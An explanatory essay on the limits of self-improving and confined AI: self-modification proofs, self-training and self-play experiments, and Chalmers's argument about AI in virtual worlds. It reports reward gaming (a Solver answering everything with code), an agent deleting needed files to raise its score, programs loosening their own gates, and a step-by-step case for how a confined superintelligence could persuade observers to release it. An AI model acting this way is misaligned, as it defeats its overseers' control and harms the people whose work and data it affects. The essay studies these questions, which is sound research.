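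Even here, pursuing points could lead the agent away from the observer's purpose. Suppose the system counts a proof as new whenever its text differs from earlier ones. The agent could prove one easy theorem, then earn points forever by adding pointless steps to the proof. The checker would be right to accept each version, but the agent would make no progress on the Riemann hypothesis.

The same example shows how much depends on scale. A program that writes out every possible string of symbols and submits each to a proof checker has perfect feedback and complete coverage, and it will eventually find any proof that exists. But if the shortest proof has 10,000 characters from an alphabet of 50, there are about 10¹⁶⁹⁹⁰ strings of that length, so no conceivable growth in computing power would make this practical. The agent has to become much better at choosing what to try, and Schaul's conditions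 do not explain how.

Outside mathematics, feedback is the harder problem. An agent can use good feedback to correct its behaviour, but it cannot use feedback to discover that the feedback itself is wrong. If a built-in critic scores confident answers slightly higher, the agent may learn to sound more and more confident, and it cannot learn from anything inside the system that the observer wanted accuracy.

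Schaul's remedy is to have the agent play many language games, each with rules for a conversation and a way to score it. A negotiation, for example, could be scored by the value of the final deal. Designing a good score for one narrow game is easier than designing a single score for all intelligent behaviour. The system then needs only a judge to decide which games are worth playing, and the judge can do this after seeing their effects. It can be less precise than a judge that has to assess every sentence, but it still has to recognise useful effects.

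Schaul concedes that the process may drift away from what the observer wants and that language games do not prevent this. He adds that if the agent invents and chooses among its own games, the larger game of self-improvement has no well-defined feedback. He expects that people who build a superintelligence will, in practice, keep checking and adjusting it. This seems wise, but every adjustment would let information in, so the system would no longer be closed.

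One limit remains even with good feedback, wide coverage and unlimited computing. By Gödel's theorem, a proof checker with fixed, consistent axioms can never confirm some truths of arithmetic. If those axioms could neither prove nor refute the Riemann hypothesis, the agent could search forever without settling it. The hypothesis would then have to be true, because if it were false, a finite calculation could refute it. The agent could settle the question only by adopting stronger axioms, and it could not use the old checker to determine which ones to trust.

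### Bringsjord's argument about Turing machines

The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord drew a broader conclusion from the theory of computation. As Chalmers presents his argument, a Turing-level machine can never create a super-Turing machine, one that can solve problems no Turing machine can. Ordinary AI is at the Turing level, and every later generation of machines will be too, so Bringsjord concludes that they will never reach superintelligence.

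No Turing machine can tell, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop. A Turing machine also can't write a second program that does this, because a single program that wrote the second one and then ran it would do it too, which is impossible.

Chalmers replies that intelligence is not the same as a machine's computational level. If human minds are at the Turing level, then so are those of mice, apes and Einstein, and nobody has shown that Einstein was close to the limit of intelligence at that level. Chess, for example, has finitely many positions, so a Turing machine with enough time and memory could play it perfectly. A machine could also be far better than any human at many other things without going beyond the Turing level.

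He also replies that the impossibility proof covers only what a machine can do with its own resources and digital inputs and outputs. If nature contains processes that no Turing machine can imitate, an ordinary AI might learn to manipulate them. It could then send out ordinary instructions for building a super-Turing machine that uses them. This reply does not help a mind in a simulation that runs on an ordinary computer, because nothing in its world is beyond a Turing machine. Such a mind has to rely on Chalmers's point that there is plenty of room below the limit.

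Bringsjord also argues that human minds are super-Turing and that AI, which is not, can never match them. Chalmers sees little reason to accept the claim about human minds, and thinks the arguments for it from Gödel's theorem fail. Even if it were true, he adds, our abilities would presumably come from some natural process in the brain, and engineers might be able to build that process into a machine.

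A super-Turing machine would have no advantage with the random safe, since its extra power would tell it nothing about the coin tosses.

### The Gödel machine and the Löbian obstacle

If a program can improve itself without going beyond the Turing level, it still needs a way to check that a change is an improvement. The strictest proposal is the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which can rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that searches for improvements, but only after formally proving that the change is beneficial (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026, *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*).

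For some changes, such a proof is easy. If a new sorting routine always gives the same result as the old one in fewer steps, the machine can prove this and switch. For other changes, there may be no proof. Zhang and colleagues show that no algorithm can decide, for every possible change, whether it is an improvement. Suppose a change makes a program finish a long calculation before giving a better answer than it did before. The change helps only if the calculation ends, and no algorithm can determine this for every calculation. A Gödel machine leaves its code alone when it has no proof, which is safe but means it will miss some real improvements.

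A Gödel machine's proofs also depend on the axioms its designers gave it about its own workings, its surroundings and what counts as a benefit. If the machine is sealed and its axioms about the outside are false, it may correctly prove from them that a harmful change is beneficial.

The machine faces a deeper difficulty when one version has to rely on the proofs of the next. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem says that a consistent formal system with enough arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. Löb's theorem, which extends this result, says that if such a system T can prove the statement "if T proves P, then P is true," then T can also prove P itself. T can therefore prove that a proof of P would be reliable only when it can already prove P.

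Gödel's theorem follows from Löb's. If T could prove its own consistency, it could prove that it never proves "0 = 1", and hence that if it proves "0 = 1", then 0 = 1. By Löb's theorem, T could then prove "0 = 1", so it would be inconsistent.

Suppose a program acts only if it can prove from the axioms of T that the action is safe. Its goal is to build a faster successor that follows the same rule.

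1. The program can prove that its successor will take only actions that T proves safe.
2. To approve the successor, it must conclude that those actions really are safe.
3. It therefore needs the principle that if T proves an action safe, the action is safe.
4. By Löb's theorem, T can prove this principle for a particular action only if T already proves that the action is safe.
5. The program would therefore have to prove the safety of each of its successor's actions in advance, and there would be little point in building a faster successor.

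LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* calls this failure of trust the "Löbian obstacle". An agent tiles if it creates successors like itself. A Gödel machine meets the obstacle if it tries to replace its proof searcher with a better one that will later approve changes nobody has thought of yet.

The program could avoid the difficulty by using stronger axioms than its successor. If it assumes T and that everything T proves is true, it can approve a successor that uses T alone. But that successor can approve only a program with still weaker axioms. A program that started with ten layers of such assumptions could approve ten generations, each able to prove less than its parent.

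People trust their future selves without such a proof, which suggests that the demand for proof is the problem. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits the researcher Stuart Armstrong with observing that Löb's theorem does not apply to probabilistic reasoning. It then sketches several theorems about agents that choose whatever they expect to have the best results.

The simplest case is an agent that makes one complete plan for every situation it might meet. If only its outward behaviour affects the results, any plan in which it rewrites itself has an equally good alternative in which it behaves the same way without the rewrite. The agent therefore never has a positive reason to rewrite itself. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because the agent settles everything in advance and never has to trust a later version of itself that it cannot predict.

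An agent that decides one situation at a time has more need for trust, but it can get stuck with a worse outcome. In an example from Demski and colleagues, an agent presses a red or a green button, loses its memory of the choice, and presses again. It gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks its other choice is 80 per cent likely to be red, then red is worth $4 on average and green only $2. It therefore presses red, although two green presses would pay twice as much as two red ones. To prove that this sort of agent will not want to rewrite itself, Demski and colleagues have to assume that it never faces such traps, which they call a "bold and unjustifiable assumption".

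They also try weaker assumptions, one of which is that the agent knows, in effect, what its own later calculations will conclude. According to *Tiling Without Omniscience*, a follow-up to their work, errors in this knowledge carry over to the final result without growing, but nothing guarantees they will shrink as the agent learns. An agent that already knew the results of all its future calculations would be the ideal reasoner, who gains nothing from deduction. The theorems therefore avoid the Löbian obstacle partly by assuming that much of the reasoning is already done.

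### Learning after self-modification

Zhang and colleagues note that researchers who build self-improving systems have replaced Schmidhuber's proofs with tests. A program tries a change, measures its performance on some examples and keeps the change if the score goes up. This avoids the Löbian obstacle, but a program that keeps rewriting itself can become so flexible that its test scores no longer indicate how well it will perform on new examples.

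Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, work out when this happens. Suppose a program has to sort points on a line into two groups. It fits a polynomial to labelled examples and predicts each point's group from the polynomial's sign at that point. A polynomial of degree d can reproduce any labelling of d + 1 different points, so one of degree 19 will fit 20 examples perfectly even if someone assigned the labels by tossing a coin. A rule fixed beforehand would fit such labels only about once in a million times. A perfect score would therefore be strong evidence that the fixed rule had captured a real pattern, but it is no evidence that the polynomial has.

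The VC dimension of a family of rules measures its capacity. It is the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way, and for polynomials of degree d it is d + 1. Suppose the program can also raise the degree whenever that improves its score on the examples it has. Each increase looks sensible at the time, but if nothing stops the process, capacity grows without limit.

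Wang and colleagues combine into one family every rule that a program could ever reach through its own way of choosing changes. They prove that the program keeps a general guarantee of learning if and only if this family's VC dimension, a measure of its capacity, is finite. The guarantee is that for any desired accuracy and any level of confidence short of certainty, some fixed number of examples is enough, wherever the examples come from. If the VC dimension is infinite, no fixed number is enough for every source.

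One proposal is that a program accept a change only if it passes two gates: a cap on capacity, which the designers set before the program sees the test examples, and a minimum improvement on those examples. Suppose the test is large enough to measure every allowed rule's error rate to within 1 percentage point, and the designers want each change to reduce the true error rate by at least 2 points. The measured rate must then fall by at least 4 points, because the old rule may be 1 point better than it looked and the new one 1 point worse.

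This safeguard also limits how often the program can improve. If its error rate starts at 30 per cent and the best rule under the cap has a rate of 10 per cent, it can pass the gates at most ten times. To improve further, it needs a higher cap, and doubling the cap requires roughly twice as many examples for the same precision. A program that still receives data can raise the cap as the data accumulate, but a sealed program has a fixed stock of outside examples. It can make up more, but the proof assumes that every example comes independently from the same source as the cases the program will face later.

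Wang and colleagues show that even a super-Turing machine, a more powerful kind of computer, would not move this limit unless it gave the program new rules to choose from, and those rules would then count towards its capacity. A machine with too little memory, however, may be unable to learn things that an ordinary computer could learn from the same examples.

The theorem concerns worst-case guarantees, so a program that crosses the boundary may still learn well in practice. Large neural networks can memorise randomly assigned labels, yet they often make good predictions when trained on correct ones. The theorem also has little to do with problems whose answers the program can check by calculation. A program that factors 8,051 does not need test cases, because a single multiplication shows whether its answer is right.

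For problems that do depend on examples, the gates work only while they stay in place. A program that can edit its own gates may loosen them when they block a change that would raise its score. Wang and colleagues suggest making the gates unchangeable, having something outside the program enforce them, or requiring the program to show that each change to a gate preserves the cap. The last option again requires the program to establish that its own future judgments are reliable, a problem they do not claim to have solved.

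## What experiments with self-training and self-play show

Programs have trained on their own output for years, and some have improved greatly, but few were as isolated as the term "self-training" suggests. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) defines self-improvement so that it can include teacher models, verifiers and automated evaluators, as long as people don't have to keep supervising the loop. To learn from such experiments about a mind in a closed environment, you need to know what the researchers cut the program off from and what could still correct it.

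### AlphaZero

AlphaZero, which David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind described in *Science* in 2018, is the clearest case of a program that got far beyond what it was given. It learned chess, Go and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) from the rules alone, without studying human games.

AlphaZero has a neural network that estimates how promising each move in a position is and who will win. Before each move, the program uses these estimates to explore hundreds of possible continuations, then picks a move. After the game, it trains the network to predict the moves that the search favoured and the game's result.

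A program that only imitates its own output can at best copy itself. AlphaZero avoids this by training its network to imitate a search that plays better than the network does alone. The network may rate highly a capture that loses the queen two moves later, but the search will find the loss. The search also improves each time the network does, so the network always has a better player to imitate.

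AlphaZero started with random moves and learned chess by playing about 44 million games against itself in nine hours, on thousands of specialised chips. It then played 1,000 games against Stockfish, a leading chess program, and won 155, drew 839 and lost 6. The match used settings close to those of computer-chess championships, after critics complained that Stockfish's settings had put it at a disadvantage in an earlier match. AlphaZero also won 91 per cent of its games against Elmo, a champion shogi program, and 61 per cent against its predecessor at Go.

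The rules of chess determine which moves are best, so AlphaZero could work out their consequences with a great deal of computing and no outside information. Its world was also very small. Artificial-life programs in similar worlds soon stop producing anything new, but AlphaZero shows that a small closed world doesn't always lead to stagnation.

### Model collapse and how to avoid it

Ilia Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, studied a training loop with nothing to correct it. They trained a small language model, OPT-125M, on Wikipedia articles, had it write new text, trained a successor on that text, and repeated the process. They measured each generation's perplexity on real articles. A perplexity of 20 means the next token is as hard to predict as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens.

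Perplexity rose from about 20 to 28, an increase in average loss of roughly half a bit per token. In one example, the ninth-generation model responded to a prompt about medieval church towers by listing jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When the researchers kept a tenth of the original articles in the training data, the models got only slightly worse.

Rare things disappear first. Suppose an expression occurs in one sentence in a thousand, and each generation of a model trains on a thousand sentences from the one before. There is a 37 per cent chance that the first batch will not contain the expression, and if it doesn't, later generations have nothing to relearn it from. Common expressions take its place, and the text becomes more and more uniform.

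Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that developers don't usually throw away their old data. They trained small language models over several rounds, starting with simple children's stories. When each round's output replaced the earlier data, the error on real stories rose with each round. When they added the output to all the earlier data, including the original stories, the error stayed level or fell slightly. They found the same contrast in models that generate images and molecules.

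A simple case shows why keeping the data helps. Suppose a program has to estimate one number. In each round it produces a batch of noisy values around its current estimate, then averages its data to get a new estimate. Let v be the variance that the noise in one batch adds to the error.

- If each batch replaces the one before, the errors pile up, and after n rounds the variance is nv.
- If the program keeps every batch, the newest one makes up only 1/n of the data in round n. It shifts the estimate by 1/n of its own error and adds v/n² to the variance. The total is v(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …), which never exceeds about 1.65v.

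After 100 rounds, the typical error is ten times its original size if the program replaces its data, but only about 1.3 times if it keeps them. Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved a similar result for linear regression, which fits a line or plane to data.

The error in this example never falls below its starting value v. In the earlier mixture model, a shrinking share of fresh outside data could remove the error. Old data can only keep the error from growing, because they contain no new information about the number. Keeping the original data therefore prevents collapse but does not explain how a program could improve.

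### Language models that write their own exercises

Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, tried to train a language model without ready-made exercises. One small model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, plays both the Challenger, which writes instructions, and the Solver, which answers them. A separate reward model scores the answers. Training pushes the Solver towards high scores and the Challenger towards instructions on which the Solver scores badly.

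GPT-4o then compared the trained model's answers with the original model's on a standard set of instructions. The trained model won 40.6 per cent of the comparisons. Ties were counted separately, so a model no better than the original would win a third of the time rather than half. A model trained on Alpaca, a set of instructions that a larger language model had generated from a few human-written examples, won 40.9 per cent. Applying self-play to the Alpaca-trained model raised its win rate to 43.1 per cent.

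The model's own instructions were thus about as useful as the ready-made ones, but the reward model that scored the answers still brought in outside information, since people's preferences had helped shape it. With a different reward model, the Solver learned to answer most requests with Python code, regardless of their content. To discourage this, Kuba and colleagues had the original model grade the quality of each exchange and added that grade to the score.

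In Absolute Zero, a system by Andrew Zhao and colleagues (2025), the model writes short programs and answers questions about them. A computer runs the programs to check the answers, so no answer can fool the judge in this way. If a program doubles a number, for example, the model may have to predict the output for the input 3, find an input that gives 6, or work out the program from a few pairs of inputs and outputs.

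R-Zero, by Chengsong Huang and colleagues (2025), has no such check. A Questioner writes mathematical problems, a Solver answers each one several times, and the loop treats the most common answer as correct. If a fraction p of the answers agree with it, the Questioner's basic reward is

1 − 2|p − ½|.

The Questioner's reward is 1 when half of the Solver's answers agree and 0.2 when nine in ten do, so the Questioner learns to write problems that the Solver finds hard but can sometimes solve. However, if the Solver gives the same wrong answer six times out of ten, the loop marks that answer as correct, and training makes it more common.

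*When Updating Stops Being Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares both systems on the same starting model, Qwen3-4B-Base, which averaged 36.3 per cent on ten tests of mathematics and general reasoning. Absolute Zero raised the average to 41.4 and R-Zero to 43.2. On a model twice the size, the average rose from 43.3 to 47.2 with Absolute Zero and 48.3 with R-Zero. R-Zero scored higher despite having the worse judge, perhaps because seven of the ten tests were in mathematics, which R-Zero practises directly, while Absolute Zero practises programming.

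These gains didn't last when training continued. In a separate run of R-Zero, accuracy on mathematical problems peaked at 43.0 per cent in the fourth round and fell to 28.9 per cent by the fifteenth. Wang and colleagues tracked six methods, including Absolute Zero, for 15 rounds, and all of them improved, levelled off and then declined. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern for a self-training method called EasyRL. Two mathematical models gained 3.2 and 5.3 points in the first three rounds, but further training helped little or made them worse.

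Absolute Zero reports that its model tended to drift towards trivial programs that only return their input. The computer always runs these programs correctly, but the model learns nothing from them, so it can decline even with accurate feedback. This is a failure of coverage, one of Schaul's three conditions, rather than of feedback.

To measure how narrow self-written exercises can be, Yu and colleagues had several models write 1,000 requests each and estimated how many distinct kinds each set contained. With no examples to start from, DeepSeek-V4 and GPT-5.5 produced the equivalent of about 12 and 11 kinds, more than the other two models tested. The best method of using a pool of 175 existing instructions produced about 29 kinds, compared with 20 in the pool itself. A small amount of outside material at the start can therefore greatly broaden what a sealed program practises, even beyond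 the variety of that material.

### Measuring what is left to learn

Two groups have tried to detect when a self-play loop is running out of useful material. Both measure what they call learnable information gain, but in different ways.

Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, use epiplexity, the measure of learnable structure described earlier. They train an observer model on the exercises a loop generated. For each token, they compare the penalty when the observer first processes it with the penalty after training. If the observer first assigns a token a probability of 1/8 and later assigns it 1/2, the penalty falls from 3 bits to 1, and the token adds 2 bits to the total.

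Liu and colleagues applied this to the kinds of programming exercise that Absolute Zero uses. Exercises in which a model has to work out the program contained much more learnable structure than the other two kinds. As observers got larger, they extracted more structure at first and then less. Liu and colleagues attribute the decline to larger observers memorising the exercises instead of learning their patterns. Over repeated rounds of self-play, the amount of structure fluctuated sharply instead of growing, while the model's performance declined and its exercises became more alike.

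Small experiments led researchers to conclude that a self-training loop needs three things to keep improving: exercises that are easier to set and check than to solve, a model whose capacity grows, and new material from outside. The experiments do not show that this combination works, and adding outside material would mean the environment was no longer closed.

In September 2026, Wang and colleagues proposed a cheaper measure. After each round they train a very small language model on the text from that round, then use it to score the next round's text. If L is the small model's average penalty per token, the gain is

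L(new text) − L(old text).

If the small model's penalty is 2.0 on the old text and 2.3 on the new, the gain is 0.3. When the small model fits the old text perfectly, the gain equals the relative entropy between the two rounds plus the change in the text's entropy, which measures how varied the text is.

Two rounds can differ even when the gain is zero. Suppose the old text gives two answers equally often and the new text always gives the first. The small model assigns each answer a probability of 1/2, so its penalty is 1 bit in both cases and the gain is zero. The relative entropy is 1 bit, but the loss of variety cancels it. This is useful because a loop whose answers are becoming more uniform has little left to learn. But a burst of nonsense would produce a large gain, because the small model could not predict it, so a large gain is a sign of new patterns but not evidence that they are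 correct.

In the long R-Zero run, the gain reached zero in the third round, one round before accuracy peaked. Across the six methods, the gain fell below a tenth of its initial value one to four rounds before accuracy peaked. Wang and colleagues say the decline in the R-Zero run began in round 9, but by their figures accuracy had already dropped from 43.0 to 38.3 per cent by round 8.

A rule that stops training after two rounds of low gain raised the six methods' average accuracy from 39.0 to 46.3 per cent. Using the test answers to choose when to stop would have raised it by at most one more point. Wang and colleagues then built a training method around the measure of gain, which reached 53.6 per cent on the seven mathematical tests. Adding outside data raised this to 55.7 per cent.

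### Whether training adds abilities

Even when self-training raises a model's score, it may only make the model more reliable at things it could already do. Researchers test this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If its chance of solving a problem is p each time and the attempts are independent, it will solve it within k attempts with probability

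1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Suppose a model solves one problem half the time and another 2 per cent of the time, so its pass@1 is 26 per cent. After training, it solves the first problem 95 per cent of the time and never solves the second, which raises its pass@1 to 47.5 per cent. The trained model is more reliable on a single attempt, but it can solve fewer problems. Given 256 attempts at each, the original model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained one would solve only the first.

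Yang Yue and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in real models. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, they compared models before and after reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat answers that earned a reward. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. The original models were already fairly likely to produce most of the trained models' solutions. The researchers concluded that current training methods mainly help a model find solutions it could already produce.

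Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia (2025) reached a different conclusion in *ProRL*. They trained a small reasoning model for more than 2,000 steps, much longer than usual, on 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and following instructions. The trained model succeeded on some tasks that the original model failed however many attempts it had. The gains were largest where the original model was weak. On some mathematical tests, where it was already strong, they found the same narrowing as Yue and colleagues.

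Both groups could be right. Training on familiar kinds of problems may mostly make a model more reliable, while long training on varied and unfamiliar tasks may add abilities. Both experiments used problems that came with outside answers or tests, so neither involved a sealed program.

Pass@k can also overstate what a model can do. Answers in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a common test, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would get about 23 per cent of the problems right at least once in 256 attempts at each. Researchers therefore have to check the reasoning as well as the answer before concluding that the original model knew how to solve a problem.

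For long tasks, making a model more reliable can amount to giving it a new ability. Suppose a proof has ten steps, and a model gets each one right 20 per cent of the time. Its chance of completing the proof is about one in ten million, so even 256 attempts would almost certainly fail. If training raises its success on each step to 90 per cent, it will complete the proof about 35 per cent of the time. The model could already do each step, but only after training can it prove the theorem in practice.

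Pass@k matters more to a sealed mind if it has a verifier. With a proof checker, the mind can try 256 proofs, keep the one that works and train on it, but without one it may produce the right answer once in 256 attempts and have no way to tell which one it is.

The dispute is still unresolved, but there is now some evidence about models trained on their own judgments. Wang and colleagues measured both reliability and range in the R-Zero run. From the second round to the fourth, pass@8, the share of problems solved at least once in eight attempts, rose slightly from 73.8 to 75.4 per cent. Pass@1, the share solved in a single attempt, rose too. Prolonged training on its own judgments then made the model less reliable and less versatile. By round 15, pass@8 had fallen to 55.6 per cent, and the average number of different correct solutions per problem had dropped by almost half.

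### Agents in restricted environments

In *Survival is the Only Reward*, Dodgson, Alhajir and colleagues (2026) replaced the judge with the physical state of a computer. They put Qwen 2.5 7B, a small language model, in a network of simulated machines and told it to find and free storage space for backups. The model wrote and ran code, and later trained only on attempts that had increased the available space.

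In separate trials, the original model took control of an average of 5.2 gigabytes per run. After one round of training the figure was 18.1, and after twelve rounds it was 25.6. Nearly two-thirds of the improvement came in the first round. Each round also included 500 examples from an outside collection, to keep the model from losing abilities it already had.

Free disk space works as a score in Dodgson and colleagues' method, although they say the environment gives no score and so a program cannot exploit a faulty one. Free space can be a poor score because the machines' reliable measurements of it don't show whether freeing it was a good idea. A program can free space by deleting files that people need, and the model sometimes damaged its simulated network so badly that the researchers had to generate a new one.

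In *RSIGym*, Meng, Du and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI agent could improve another model without internet access. RSIGym gives the agent services for training, running and testing models. In the offline run, Claude Opus 5 had to improve Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base on 89 tasks done in a computer terminal, and could change only the training data. Claude invented practice tasks, collected about 2,600 records of models working on them, and trained nine versions of Qwen.

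Early versions did badly because the training data mixed the model's private reasoning into its visible messages, and the model learned to skip the reasoning. Claude found the problem and submitted a version trained on 690 records of the original model's own work. With three attempts at each task, this version succeeded in 21 of 267 attempts (7.9 per cent), compared with 28 (10.5 per cent) for the original model.

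A difference of seven attempts in a single run could easily be due to chance, so the result is better evidence that the model didn't improve than that it got worse. It is also weak evidence about the effect of cutting off the internet, because the drop was still five attempts when Claude did the same job with internet access. Meng and colleagues blame the fixed training procedure, which left the agent little room to do more than reproduce what the model could already do. When Claude had internet access and could also change the training settings and the code through which the model uses its tools, the success rate rose to 27.0 per cent.

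In the offline run, Claude trained a far weaker model and could also supply examples as a teacher, so this was not a case of a model improving itself either. Plenty of information was available, so a lack of it was not the only obstacle.

In another run, Qwen3.8-27B tried to improve itself, with no stronger teacher in charge. It tested several trained versions on six tasks and chose one that scored 0.75, up from 0.58 for the original. On all 37 tasks in the official test, the chosen version scored 0.563 and the original 0.567. The apparent improvement came from choosing the best result on a very small test. A minimum-improvement rule is supposed to guard against this.

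### OpenAI's mathematical manuscripts

Mathematics is better suited to working without outside data, because a computer can check a fully written-out proof. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*, OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, and nearly every result came from a single agent responding to a single prompt. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

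International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists among the claimed results a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in the theory of computation, and a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. If most of the results hold up, a model can derive a great deal of new mathematics from what it has already learned. But this was not a self-training experiment. The model had learned from human mathematics, and OpenAI has not shown that it improved by training on these results.

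OpenAI also published many of the proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42 per cent of the main results have a Lean version. Human readers have to check the rest, and some of those have already failed. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three manuscripts less than 24 hours after release. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems* traces the withdrawals to a sign error in one paper that also affected two related ones, and says OpenAI revised 14 others. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but thinks some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones.

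A Lean check guarantees that a formal statement follows from the axioms, but not that the statement means what the accompanying paper claims. For example, Lean would accept a proof that every even prime greater than 2 is a perfect square, because there are no such primes. A longer theorem could have a similar defect that is much harder to spot.

A mismatch between paper and code has already turned up in OpenAI's earlier work. In September the company announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean code does not correspond to the written proof. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The checker accepted the code, but people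 had to discover that its proof differed from the one in the paper.

Much else has not been independently verified. OpenAI's advisory group of mathematicians has not endorsed the findings, and OpenAI has not published its prompts. It also has not released the problems the model failed to solve, which Sutherland wants to see. In late October, OpenAI announced a proof about Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, but withheld all 1,147 pages while a committee of physicists decided what to do with them.

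### Where a verifier can come from inside

The table lists what each experiment cut off and what could still correct the program. It includes the two studies of reinforcement learning for comparison, although neither cut anything off.

| Experiment | What it sealed off | What could still correct the program | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Human games | The rules of the game | 155 wins, 839 draws and 6 losses against Stockfish |
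| Shumailov and colleagues | Outside text after the first round | Nothing | Perplexity rose from about 20 to 28 |
| Gerstgrasser and colleagues | New outside data | The original data, kept in every round | Error stayed level or fell slightly |
| Language Self-Play (Kuba and colleagues) | Ready-made instructions | An outside reward model and the original model's grades | Won 40.6% against the original model, where a third means no change |
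| Absolute Zero, run by Wang and colleagues | Human-written exercises | A computer that runs the programs | Rose from 36.3% to 41.4%; longer training led to decline |
| R-Zero, run by Wang and colleagues | Human-written exercises and answers | The model's own most common answer | Rose from 36.3% to 43.2%; longer training led to decline |
| Programming self-play (Liu and colleagues) | Human-written exercises | A computer that runs the programs | Learnable structure fluctuated instead of growing |
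| Yue and colleagues | Nothing | Known answers and tests | Better with one attempt, worse with many |
| ProRL | Nothing | Known answers and tests | Solved some tasks that the original model never solved |
| Storage experiment (Dodgson and colleagues) | Human judgments of the model's work | The amount of disk space freed | Rose from 5.2 to 25.6 gigabytes per run |
| RSIGym offline run (Meng and colleagues) | The internet | Test results and a stronger teacher | Fell from 28 to 21 successes in 267 attempts |
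| OpenAI's manuscripts | Not a sealed experiment | Lean, for about 42% of the main results | 722 manuscripts, three of them withdrawn within a day |

Board games have a complete verifier, because their rules decide who has won. A program can also fully check formal mathematical proofs and the solutions to many puzzles, such as a Sudoku or a factorisation. Programming has only a partial verifier, because a computer can show what a program does and how fast it runs, but somebody has to specify what it should do. Designers can seal all these verifiers in with a learning program, and they will work just as well without outside contact.

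Even in these fields, a verifier checks only the work submitted to it. Lean can confirm that a proof is valid but not that the theorem is interesting, and a program that practises only trivial exercises will still get perfect scores. AlphaZero needed less help choosing its exercises because its opponent improved whenever it did.

Writing, advice and most questions of value have no such verifier. Yu and colleagues find that self-play research is concentrated in fields where a computer can check the answers. They also tested nine models as judges on 150 cases in which length, formatting or a confident tone might mislead them. Without instructions on what to look for, the judges picked the right answer 36 to 54 per cent of the time, so most did no better than chance. With a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer, they picked it 64 to 84 per cent of the time. Designers could give a closed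 program a rubric, but the program could not use the rubric to check whether its criteria were the right ones.

The empirical sciences need measurements. A sealed program can run simulated chemical experiments and discover consequences of the simulation that its designers never noticed. But if the designers got the strength of a chemical bond wrong, the program will also discover the consequences of that mistake, and every simulated test will confirm them.

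## Whether a confined system could act on the world outside

A program that learned chemistry from a faulty simulation would make mistakes in a real laboratory. If it had also never encountered a person, it might be just as bad at influencing the people who work there. But Chalmers argued in 2010 that a superintelligence in a virtual world would almost certainly get out if it wanted to.

Chalmers came to this conclusion while looking for a safe way to build AI. An AI with a body in our world could hurt people or compete with them for space and energy. An AI in a virtual world can do neither directly, and people could study how it behaves there before deciding whether to trust it. He calls the ideal version of this plan a "leakproof singularity", an intelligence explosion inside a virtual world from which nothing can leak out. He thinks a truly leakproof one is "impossible, or at least pointless".

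### The leakproof singularity

Chalmers's argument goes roughly as follows:

1. People who put an AI in a virtual world want something from it, if only to learn whether it is safe.
2. To get anything from it, they have to observe it.
3. When they observe it, what happens inside the virtual world affects them.
4. The observers can give the AI more access to our world, and what they see may affect whether they do.
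5. The AI has some information about the observers, because people designed its world.
6. A superintelligence could work out from this information what would lead the observers to give it access.
7. So a superintelligence that wants access will almost certainly get it.

Steps 2 and 3 are close to logical truths. If nothing in the virtual world could make any difference to the people outside, they could learn nothing by running it, whether it contained an ant colony or a superintelligence. Builders could in principle avoid the arrangement in step 4, but Chalmers thinks many of the benefits of advanced AI may depend on giving it such access. Step 5 holds for nearly any designed world, although it leaves open how much the design reveals.

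Step 6 is a guess about capability. It may be right, but it doesn't follow from anything about observation. The word "leak" obscures this because it refers to information in step 3 and to the AI itself in step 7. Information can leave a system that has no ability to persuade its observers, as when astronomers observe stars.

The conclusion also depends on what the AI wants. Chalmers leans towards David Hume's view that a perfectly rational mind could have any values, so intelligence alone would not make an AI want to leave. But many ordinary goals might. The computer running a virtual world limits how far an AI inside it can improve, so an AI that only wanted to prove harder theorems could have a reason to want a bigger computer, which it would have to get from outside.

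A confined AI might get out without tricking anyone, if its observers correctly judged that it was safe and useful and released it. Yampolskiy thought that people should never release such an AI, even with reason to believe it was benign. Chalmers disagrees in his 2012 reply, because he expects somebody to eventually build an unconfined AI+ anyway and would prefer the first one to be benign.

He is also more hopeful about systems short of superintelligence. He expects that people could observe early AI and AI+ in virtual worlds for at least a while without giving them control over our world, and he recommends building them there despite his own argument.

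### How much the AI knows about its observers

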